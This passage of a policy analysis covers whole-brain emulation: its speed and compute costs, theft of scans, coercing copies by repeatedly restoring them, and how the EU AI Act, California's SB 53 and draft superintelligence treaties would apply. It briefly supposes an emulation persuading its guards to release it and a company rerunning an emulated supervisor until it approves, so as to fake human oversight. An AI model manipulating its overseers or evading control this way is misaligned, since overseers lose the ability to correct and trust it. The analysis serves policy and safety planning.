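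All the chips must finish one step and exchange signals before any can start the next. A step can last 100 microseconds at human speed and 20 at five times human speed. With 20,000 chips, each one simulates about 4.3 million neurons, which takes about 11 microseconds per step. At five times human speed, that leaves about nine microseconds for communication. At ten times human speed, a step could last only ten microseconds, which is less than the calculation alone takes. The memo therefore puts the maximum at about five times human speed.

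More chips would shorten the calculation, but network delay limits the gain. At 100 times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to make a round trip across the network. Real simulations are still far slower. The 2024 model with 86 billion simplified neurons ran on 14,000 chips at roughly 1/120 of human speed.

Salamon imagined a country using a four-year lead to give its emulated researchers 4,000 years of thinking time. At five times human speed, however, they would get 20 years.

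By contrast, Hanson (2012) assumed in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that an emulation's cost would rise in proportion to its speed, up to about ten million times human speed. Hanson has argued that the fastest known circuits could use 10,000 cycles for each firing of a neuron and still run a million times faster than a brain, if energy and cooling were cheap enough.

The memo's estimate is for a data centre full of chips that companies already buy, while Hanson's would need special circuits packed closely together. At 1,000 times human speed, a simulation step lasts a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so a signal could not cross a large data centre within one step. The chips simulating distant brain regions would not have to exchange signals at every step, though, because signals between those regions take milliseconds to arrive in a real brain.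 A thousandfold speed-up may well be possible, but not with hardware now on sale.

### How many could run at once

The memo assumes that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. If 1% of them ran emulations, there would be 50, and at five times human speed they would do as much thinking as 250 people. Making the emulations would require destroying the brains of the people emulated, and renting the chips would cost about $70 billion over Salamon's four years. Hiring 250 people would be much cheaper.

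The 100 million is a forecast from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid AI progress. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the actual count at more than 15 million in January 2026. One per cent of that would run seven emulations. At the forecast's growth rate of 2.25-fold a year, the stock would reach about 34 million by the end of 2026 and 76 million by the end of 2027. The forecast therefore looks a little high but not absurd, and some suppliers are growing faster than that rate. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, had doubled in one quarter to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

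These totals may be misleading for emulation because they usually compare chips by speed rather than memory. A new chip with twice the speed of an H100 but the same memory would count as two H100s, even though it could hold only as much of a brain as one.

A single company could run dozens of emulations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, enough for 50 to 125 emulations if it stopped doing everything else. But it would have little commercial reason to do so. By the memo's figures, one copy of a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 H100s, so a million chips could run between 62,500 and 125,000 copies. Even if future models needed 100 chips each, the million chips needed for 50 emulations could run 10,000 AI agents instead.

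Better hardware would narrow the gap with human workers, since doubling each chip's memory would halve the number of chips needed. Compression could matter more. The memo cites Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations a second might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work, several hundred times fewer than the memo's emulation uses. Engineers might approach that figure by training a smaller network to imitate a running emulation. If this made emulations 1,000 times cheaper, each would cost $40 an hour and the same million chips would run 50,000 of them.

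But the smaller network would be a trained imitation, with the problems of other trained substitutes. The memo's author thinks it could probably reproduce a person's next few seconds, but is much less confident that it could reproduce how their beliefs would change over years. Collecting training data on those long-term changes might require running the original emulation through years of experience.

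The memo's cost estimates are based on chips available now, so they apply if advanced AI builds emulations within the next few years. If the first human emulation arrives in the late 2040s, as Schons estimates, it could be far cheaper to run.

### Why an early arrival might be gentler

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg treat cheaper computers as a reason to want emulation sooner. Like Hanson, they think the order in which the necessary technologies arrive matters a lot, and they expect slower computers to make the effects more gradual. If the first emulation costs $350 million a year, a government has time to write laws while only a few emulations exist.

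Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how abrupt the change could be. He simulated 100,000 futures, choosing at random when computers, scanning and neuroscience would each be ready. Emulation arrives once all three are ready. He then calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy at that point, because emulations start to compete with human workers at roughly a million dollars each.

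If computers are the last technology to be ready, a million dollars buys at most one emulation, and perhaps as little as a thousandth of one. People would get plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals would be running before human ones. If scanning or neuroscience is last, a million dollars usually buys fewer than 1,000 emulations, but in the most extreme quarter of cases it buys billions.

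Computers came last in 56% of the simulated futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When Sandberg used a different set of historical data on computing, neuroscience came last in 51% and computers in 32%. Governments therefore can't use the model to determine which kind of arrival to expect. Sandberg says it mostly combines his own guesses, and he is unsure how seriously to take the most extreme cases, in which the brain turns out to be surprisingly simple.

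Still, the reasoning does not depend on the exact numbers. AI companies are buying chips very quickly, while neuroscience is a long way from a human emulation. Each year this continues, emulations become less likely to arrive gradually. Speeding up the neuroscience would help only if AI developers didn't also learn the brain's algorithms from it.

### Many people scanned, or only a few

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, though they are less sure of this because it depends more on the scenario. If laboratories have already scanned thousands of people when somebody works out how to turn a scan into a running mind, emulations of thousands of different people could start running at about the same time. If scanning is instead the last problem to be solved, Sandberg points out, the first few people scanned could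 become the templates for almost every emulation. A varied population would make it harder for copies of one person to dominate, which is Shulman's worry about superorganisms.

If scanning comes first, neuroscience comes last, and this order gives the least warning. Sandberg notes that a breakthrough could come after society had watched the field fail for decades and stopped paying attention. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares emulation to stealing machines that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up nearby, instead of designing them. Years of slow progress at picking the locks would yield nothing until one more improvement gave access to all the machines.

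The two pieces of advice are compatible only if the scanning and neuroscience needed for emulation are both finished while computers are still expensive. The early scans might also be useless if they missed a protein that later proved important.

### When computing time is easy to steal

Emulations need computing time to run. If people have to pay for it, the number of emulations depends on what they or their owners can afford, and a government can tax and inspect the data centres. If computing time is easy to steal, the number depends on who is best at breaking into computers. A group could copy its most skilled emulated hackers onto each computer it captured, and the new copies could capture more.

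If emulations could run on stolen computing time, a small country with good hackers might outgrow a rich one without building any computers of its own. This could upset the balance between states very quickly, and countries that feared it would have a reason to strike first. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if they can't.

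On today's hardware, stealing computing time on this scale would be difficult. The thief would need tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and the owner would notice that they had stopped doing their usual work. A network of hijacked home computers would be too slow, because a message can take tens of milliseconds to cross the internet and return, and an emulation running at human speed has to complete hundreds of steps in that time. Stealing computing time becomes a route to power once an emulation fits on a few chips. Expensive computing therefore protects people by limiting how many emulations anyone can buy and making stolen ones hard to hide.

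Eckersley and Sandberg cautiously hope that people can keep the computers secure. Events in 2026 make this look harder. Language models can now find unknown flaws in software, and a mistake in setting up the tests caused the Claude break-ins, which better software would not have fixed. A participant in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion of the paper on a science fiction forum, adds that highly capable AI would probably find it easy to hack or enslave an emulation. The risks the paper describes might then be worse if AI arrives first, which now seems likely.

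Attackers may not always win, since defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and can disconnect the most important machines. But a repair protects only the machines that receive it, and attackers can look for machines that haven't been repaired. For at least the next few years, it would be unwise to base policy on the assumption that large data centres are secure.

Whether researchers should publish their work also depends on whether computers can be made secure. If they can, open research is safer, because many groups could build emulations at about the same time and outsiders could check the software for faults. Secrecy would tend to give one group a monopoly. If computers are insecure, publishing the software leaves a thief only a scan and some computing time to steal. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open methods and free software, because they lean towards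 thinking that computers can be made secure. After 2026, it seems more sensible for researchers to publish their methods for testing emulations but guard scans of people, and perhaps the software that runs them.

### How to coerce a copy

Somebody could also steal the emulation itself. Sandberg warned in a talk reported by Gizmodo that people might bootleg digital minds, as they do films.

A kidnapper has one victim, who remembers every threat and every lie. Somebody who holds a copy of an emulation can save its state, try a threat, watch what happens, and then restore the saved state and try something else. The emulation faces each attempt as if it were the first, while the captor learns from all of them. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

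1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. At the memo's central cost, 300 conversations that each seemed to the emulation to last an hour would cost between $2.4 million and $12 million, depending on the speed, which an intelligence agency could afford. The attempts would not really be independent, since someone who never gives in to threats would refuse all 300 times. But the captor could switch from threats to flattery, or pretend that a rescue had succeeded.

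Methods for checking whether an emulation is trustworthy would also help a captor. Shulman suggests learning a copy's loyalties through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software. A captor could use all three to find out what a copy feared and whom it loved. A captor could also control how fast the copy ran. At five times human speed, a copy could spend a year in isolation while only 73 days passed outside. Sandberg asked whether emulations should have a right to live in real time, so that they can take part in ordinary society. A captor could deny them this by running them too fast or too slow.

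An unwilling copy may do bad work or sabotage it. A captor could prevent this the way employers would in Shulman's argument, by saving the copy when it agrees to cooperate and starting each new task from that saved version.

Some people have proposed running emulations on hardware that makes copying physically impossible, or giving an emulation an internal control that lets it shut out a captor, who could then only delete it. The hardware would also rule out backups, so a fire or power failure could kill the person. The internal control would work only if the captor couldn't find and remove it. Encryption protects a scan in storage, but a normal computer has to decrypt the program to run it. The competing security companies that Chomanski proposes couldn't help a stolen copy unless they knew it existed.

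A legitimate owner would have all the same powers as a thief. Courts and inspectors could at least find the owner.

### A stolen person and a stolen model

AI companies already have to protect their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's permission. The table compares stealing a model's weights with stealing an emulation, using the example of a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each.

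| | Emulation | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Data to steal | About 2 petabytes | About 2 terabytes |
| Time to copy at 10 gigabits a second | About 19 days | About 27 minutes |
| H100s needed to run one copy | 10,000–40,000 | 8–16 |
| How a thief would control it | Threats, deception and restarts | Instructions and further training |
| What the thief gains | One person's memories, skills and identity | Broad abilities at low cost |

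A company is much more likely to notice a transfer that takes 19 days than one that takes half an hour, though in either case an employee with physical access could carry the data out on disks. A stolen emulation would also be useless to most criminals, because running it would require tens of thousands of connected chips, which very few organisations have. The likely thieves are therefore governments and large companies. That would change if compression made emulations small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

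A trained model is cheaper and better for most work, so the main reason to steal an emulation is to get a particular person. A copy of a defence minister would know state secrets, and a copy of an engineer might know how to get into a power station. If the living person or another copy still worked there, the thief would still know a lot about how they think even after the passwords were changed. Stealing an emulation is also a kidnapping, unlike stealing a trained model, and neither theft can be reversed once the thief has made hidden copies.

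### Would emulations be better at manipulating people?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists mutual understanding between people and emulations as one possible safety advantage of emulation. But understanding people could also help emulations manipulate them.

An emulation of an ordinary person would start out about as persuasive as that person. At five times human speed, it would have five minutes to think for every minute its listener took, and several copies could try out different arguments before one of them spoke. Language models already have similar advantages and cost far less, so anyone who wanted to influence millions of voters would use a model instead. The memo estimates that a model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, about a million times as much.

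Emulations might be more dangerous to people who knew the original. A copy of somebody's wife would remember private conversations that no language model had ever seen, and could mention them over the phone. An emulation might also be unusually good at persuading its guards to let it out, because it could tell them, perhaps truthfully, that it was an innocent person in prison. A trained model could make the same plea, but its guards would have less reason to believe it. No experiments have tested any of this, because no emulations exist.

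The worst case may be that someone uses a stolen emulation to practise persuading the person it was copied from. Someone who stole a copy of a president could have an ordinary AI system try arguments on it, restarting the copy after each failure until one worked, and then use that argument on the living president. The president would hear only the argument that worked and would have no way of knowing how many others had failed.

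## What current law would cover, and how the possible policies compare

Suppose an accountant leaves her brain to science. After her death, a company scans it, builds an accurate emulation that can learn, and rents it to other firms. Legislators wrote today's AI laws with trained models in mind, so the emulation's legal position depends on how courts read words such as "infer" and "train".

### Is the emulation an AI system?

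The European Union's AI Act already applies in part and should take full effect in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Act's definition of an AI system, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy, have explicit or implicit objectives, and infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings.

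Most of this fits the emulation easily. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count even biological systems as machines if they provide computing capacity. Objectives can be implicit in how a system behaves, so the accountant's goals don't need to have been programmed. The ability to learn after release is optional, so an emulation whose synapses no longer change could qualify too.

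The difficult word to apply is "infers", which in the guidelines refers largely to how developers build a system, either by machine learning or by encoding human knowledge that the system can reason with. The company could argue that it did neither, because it measured a brain and simulated the physics of neurons. The guidelines exclude physics simulations, such as weather models, even when machine learning speeds them up.

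This argument would probably fail. The exclusion is for systems with a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output, and an emulation that can prepare a tax return has more than that. The company would also almost certainly have used machine learning to trace the neurons or fit their equations. But the argument gets stronger as emulations become more faithful, because they have fewer trained parts. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

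Classifying the emulation as an AI system would bring few duties anyway, because the Act mainly regulates risky uses. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements. The rules for high-risk systems, which apply from December 2027, would cover a firm that used the emulation to choose between job applicants, but probably not one that used it for bookkeeping.

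### An emulation may be too ordinary for the strictest rules

Companies that supply general-purpose AI models have separate duties under the Act. Such a model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The definition includes models trained on large amounts of data but doesn't require such training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as likely to be general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. A model that doesn't meet this criterion still counts if it is in fact general, so the accountant's emulation probably would count.

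The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Their suppliers must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, all of which would make sense for an emulation. A model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and an emulation of an ordinary accountant would not meet that test. But the Commission can also add a model it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact. One of the Act's criteria is the number of parameters, on which an emulation with 170 trillion synapses would score very highly.

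The emulation might therefore avoid the strictest rules because its abilities are only at a human level. That would be reasonable if regulators were worried only about what one emulation could do, but less so if the danger comes from someone running a million loyal copies of it, or from a thief who can restart it until it gives in.

The duties for general-purpose models also depend on whether a developer supplies the model on the EU market. A laboratory that kept its emulations for its own research could avoid most of these duties, and the Act exempts systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes. A national project like the one Salamon imagined, with emulated researchers working in secret, would therefore fall largely outside the Act.

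### When does a scanned mind count as trained?

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Training compute is a rough guide to what a trained model can do, but not to what an emulated accountant can do, because she acquired her abilities at school and at work before she was scanned.

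If the emulation performs between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second at human speed, and all of its running counts as training, the time it takes to reach a threshold is

time = threshold ÷ operations per second

| Threshold | At human speed | At five times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (EU sign of a general-purpose model) | 1–4 days | 6–19 hours |
| 10²⁵ (EU presumption of high-impact capabilities) | 4–13 months | 23–77 days |
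| 10²⁶ (California's frontier models) | 3–11 years | 8–25 months |

Whether running an emulation counts as training it is unclear. A model's parameters normally change during training and stay fixed when people use it later. A brain changes its synapses whenever it learns, so an emulation that can learn has no separate training phase. The European Commission tells suppliers to include in training compute all computation that directly contributes to changing a model's parameters. On that reading, the computation an emulation uses to form a memory of a conversation would count as training.

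But the Act's preamble describes training as what developers do to improve a model "prior to deployment". A company that rented out its emulation on the first day could argue that no computation after that counted towards the threshold. A more careful company that let its emulation learn for a year before release might cross the threshold and take on extra duties. It could argue that it was only testing the emulation, since the guidelines exclude computation used for purely diagnostic purposes.

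An emulation with frozen synapses would have all of the accountant's skills, but running it would never bring it to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A copy that its owner restored to the same saved state every evening, as in Shulman's police force, would not reach the threshold either if each day's run counted separately. A compressed emulation that needed only 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach it.

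Counting the accountant's own life wouldn't work either. At the same rates, 30 years of living come to between 3 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above even California's threshold. But the Act counts operations on floating-point numbers, a format computers use, and her brain performed none. Training compute is therefore a poor test for emulation. It would be more useful to measure the number of copies, their total running time and their speed.

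### What California's law would miss

SB 53 is less flexible than the AI Act. It applies to frontier models, which must be foundation models, meaning that they are "trained on a broad data set", designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The company scanned the accountant's brain instead of training a model, and designed the emulation to behave like one person. A lawyer could argue that a lifetime of experience is a broad data set, but that is far from the phrase's usual meaning.

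If the emulation is not a foundation model, the company has no duties under SB 53, however many copies it runs. The law might not cover its theft either. It treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, and it defines weights as numbers that training adjusts, which might not include the accountant's emulated synapses.

SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. These include "frontier model" but not "foundation model", the definition that requires a broad data set.

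The law could soon become stricter. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2026 order asking for recommendations on independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, and kill switches. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Requiring a kill switch is sensible for a chatbot, but if an emulation turned out to be a person, the same requirement would mandate a means of killing someone without a trial.

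### Laws about people, brains and data

An emulation could also face the legal burdens of AI without having the protections of a person. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Their legislators were not thinking of copied people, but the laws also deny personhood to inanimate objects, so an emulation might be excluded even if it were not classified as AI.

Privacy law would give the accountant's scan little protection. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, but both define it as information from measuring the activity of the nervous system, and a connectome from a dead brain records only structure. The EU's general data protection law doesn't cover the dead, though member states may add their own rules. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology includes the nervous system's structure in its definition of neural data,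 but it is not binding and mainly concerns devices for living people.

The law is stricter about scanning a living person. A scan that destroys the brain kills the patient, and consent is generally no defence to homicide. Places that allow assisted dying set conditions on who qualifies and how they die, and a scan would not obviously meet them. In the closest precedent, the mathematician Thomas Donaldson asked California's courts to let others freeze him before a brain tumour destroyed his mind. An appeal court refused in 1992.

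Scanning after death is legally much easier, because many countries let people donate their bodies for research. But a donor who agreed to "research" may not have imagined that it could include running a conscious emulation of their brain. A short amendment to donation law could require separate consent for running an emulation, and it would hardly hinder neuroscience.

### Treaties to halt superintelligence

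Draft treaties against superintelligence would cover emulation much more fully than current law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor training above 10²². If learning counts as training, the accountant's emulation would need monitoring within three to nine hours and become illegal within 12 to 39 days.

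A related draft makes it likely that learning would count as training. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence, defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". It defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that takes actions in the world. The wording is deliberately broad because a treaty limited to machine learning might encourage researchers to invent other methods.

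The draft also restricts research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning", which plainly covers brain-like AI. It might also cover a project to discover the brain's update rules, depending on whether officials saw it as AI research or medicine.

People who want emulation to come first need other AI to be halted, but a halt with definitions this broad would probably stop emulation too. They would need an exemption, and a company building brain-like AI could try to use it by calling its work a partial emulation. Under the draft, an international agency would classify restricted research as either banned or controlled, so it could put emulation in the controlled group and let approved teams continue under supervision.

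### Could an emulation be the human in control?

Leaders in several countries said in 2026 that humans must always keep control of AI. If an accurate emulation is a human being, a company might satisfy such a rule by putting an emulated supervisor in charge of its AI systems. This would be convenient for the company because the supervisor could work at five times human speed and stay on duty continuously.

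Whether an emulation counts as a human could affect how SB 53 applies. The law covers, among other catastrophes, a cyberattack that a frontier model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. If an emulation had approved the attack, the developer could argue that a human was overseeing the model.

An emulated supervisor's approval would be worth less than a living person's, even though the emulation might well share human values. Whoever controlled the computer could restart the supervisor until it said yes, then show others only the last answer. Courts also couldn't easily punish it, and an attacker who broke into the data centre might capture both the AI and its supervisor. Rules on human control should therefore require a supervisor whose decision the company cannot rerun, which for now means a living human.

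An emulation with full legal rights might reasonably call this discrimination. But governments already bar people from some roles because of conflicts of interest, and an emulation that depends on the company for its continued existence has a very large conflict.

### Chips, microscopes and brain tissue

Governments need something physical to inspect to enforce any of these rules. Scher and colleagues build their agreement around AI chips because the chips are expensive and specialised, few companies can make them, and frontier AI needs thousands of them. These features would also help inspectors find emulations.

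The If Anyone Builds It draft would monitor any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. At full efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an emulation that stayed within the limit would run 19 to 63 times slower than a person, even if its owner found enough memory elsewhere. The draft also suggests connecting chips with low-bandwidth cables, so that they can run AI models but not train them. Such cables would probably also prevent an emulation from running, since its chips have to exchange signals thousands of times a second.

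But chip controls could stop working if emulations were compressed. If each emulation needed only 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 chips could run about 15 at human speed. Chip controls also don't cover earlier stages, such as mapping a brain or growing neurons in dishes.

| Point of control | What it could stop | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Running and copying human emulations | Emulations become cheap to run |
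| Microscopes | Quickly scanning a whole human brain | Simple machines with many medical uses |
| Brain tissue | Scanning people without proper consent | One preserved brain is easy to hide |
| Scan data | Theft and unlicensed copying | Data can cross borders without anyone noticing |

Controls on microscopes would be useful only for very large projects. By the 2026 memo's estimate, scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and a government would notice an order of that size. It would learn much less from an order of ten, which could be for a cancer laboratory. A team could also buy fewer machines and take longer.

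Controlling brain tissue would protect donors better than it would prevent a catastrophe. Brain banks already keep records of where their tissue came from, and a regulator could check that each donor agreed to a whole-brain scan. But a project needs only one brain, and it could have preserved that brain years before the law changed.

None of these controls would catch the discovery that opponents of emulation research fear most, an algorithm that works well in ordinary AI. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that a few researchers with common hardware might be enough to develop a new kind of machine intelligence. It proposes interviews, auditors and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would intrude on neuroscience far more than counting chips would.

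### What cloning and embryo research suggest

Human cloning is the obvious precedent for a ban on brain emulation. After scientists announced Dolly, the cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries soon made it illegal to clone a human baby. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, though many countries voted against it or abstained. The United States still has no federal ban. Nobody is known to have cloned a person.

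The bans may deserve only part of the credit for that record, because human cloning has little appeal. Dolly was the only success from 277 attempts, and parents who want a child have safer options. A cloned baby also gives no country a military advantage. Emulation also has little appeal while it is so expensive. If it became cheap and useful, a ban would come under pressure that the cloning bans never faced.

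British cloning law also shows what can happen when a legal definition predates a technology. A 1990 law defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning bypasses. In November 2001, the High Court ruled that the law therefore didn't cover cloned embryos, and Parliament passed an emergency ban within three weeks. Higher courts later decided that the 1990 law had covered them, because Parliament had meant to regulate every human embryo. European judges might read "infer" just as broadly, but a government can't count on that, or on having three weeks to pass an emergency law.

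The 14-day rule limits embryo research without banning it. In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Britain wrote this limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted similar limits. The rule was clear and easy to check, and it left room for a great deal of medical research.

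The 14-day limit on embryo research was also easy to obey, because for decades nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for about 13 days, then stopped, as the rule required. In 2021 the main international society for stem cell research dropped its ban on going past 14 days and recommended case-by-case review. Scientists have since built embryo-like structures from stem cells, which many laws don't count as embryos.

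A limit on emulation might follow the same pattern. Researchers would accept it while it didn't restrict their work, then press to relax it once they could do more. Companies could also build generic human models or "digital twins" that did not meet the legal definition. The best time to pass a limit is before anyone has invested in crossing it, but legislators know least then about where to set it.

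### The four policies compared

A ban on running human emulations has such different effects from a ban on the research that the table lists them separately.

| Policy | What it restricts | How outsiders could check | Cost to medicine | If one country refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on running | Running and copying human emulations | Inspect large data centres | Very small for now | It gains little until emulations are cheap |
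| Ban on research | Also whole-brain scans and work on update rules | Inspect laboratories and interview scientists | Large | Its results spread to everyone |
| Emulation first | Other AI | Inspect data centres and tell emulation from AI | Probably a benefit | The policy fails |
| Separate law | Consent, custody of scans, copying and treatment | Licences and audits | Small | Companies may move there |
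| Same rules as other AI | Powerful models and risky uses | Existing AI regulators | Almost none | The same problem as for AI today |

A ban on running emulations is the easiest policy to enforce, and it can still work despite some cheating, since one rogue country with a few slow emulations would not be much of a threat. But the ban would not restrict research, and it would also prevent the uses that supporters of emulation hope for, so they would want it to have an expiry date.

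A research ban would address the spillover into AI, but it would also stop maps and learning experiments that could help doctors understand epilepsy or Parkinson's disease. Scientists could evade a narrow ban by describing their work differently, and a broad ban might lead Flourish's investors to move their money to a country without one.

Of the possible policies, developing emulation first depends most on other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint American and Chinese pause would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide. Without advanced AI, emulation would take decades, far longer than either pause.

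The weakness of a separate law is that companies could design around its definition. If the law protects copies of particular people, a company has a reason to blend two emulated brains, or to replace so many parts of one with trained components that nobody can say whose copy it is. The result could be less human and harder to trust than the emulation the law was meant to regulate.

Applying the same rules to all AI, including brain emulations, avoids that incentive and costs the least to administer. But current rules are based on training and capability, so they would not cover a frozen copy of an ordinary person. Legislators could write better common rules, but they would still need separate ones on matters such as consent and inheritance.

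A country could also combine these policies, for example by writing a donation law now, banning human emulations for ten years and applying general AI rules to everything else. But nobody would know in advance whether ten years was the right length.

### A law that tightens in stages

Legislators could instead agree on new legal duties early, with each set taking effect when researchers reach a defined scientific milestone.

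| Milestone | Duties that begin |
|---|---|
| An emulation of a fly or small fish passes independent tests | Projects register and list which parts they trained |
| A model learns as the real animal does for several days | Security review before publishing new update rules |
| A mouse emulation passes the same tests | Licences for whole-human-brain scans, with separate consent and secure storage |
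| Somebody completes a whole human scan | No running without a licence and notice to other countries |
| The first human emulation runs | An independent guardian, limits on copies and speed, repeated tests of its values |
| An emulation fits on fewer than 1,000 chips | Wider inspection of data centres and rules on votes, work and policing |

Like the 14-day rule, this would leave most medical research alone. It would also avoid burdening fly researchers with rules for problems that may never arise. Independent testers would have to decide when a project had reached a milestone, because companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors and play it down to regulators. Eon's fly shows how easily outsiders can be led to overestimate progress.

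Speed is the biggest difficulty. The 2026 memo estimates that advanced AI could take emulation from unknown update rules to a human scan in 7 to 20 months. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, will not take full effect until 2028. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards the Act relies on, which was one reason for postponing its rules on high-risk systems. If officials waited for each milestone before drafting the next stage's rules, the first human emulation could be running before the rules for mice were ready.

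Legislators could reduce this risk by passing all the stages together and making the triggers automatic. They could also let a regulator pause a project that reached two milestones in quick succession. The law would still do little about a company that used the brain's learning rules without trying to emulate a brain. Such a company would reach none of the milestones, so the general AI rules would have to cover whatever it built.
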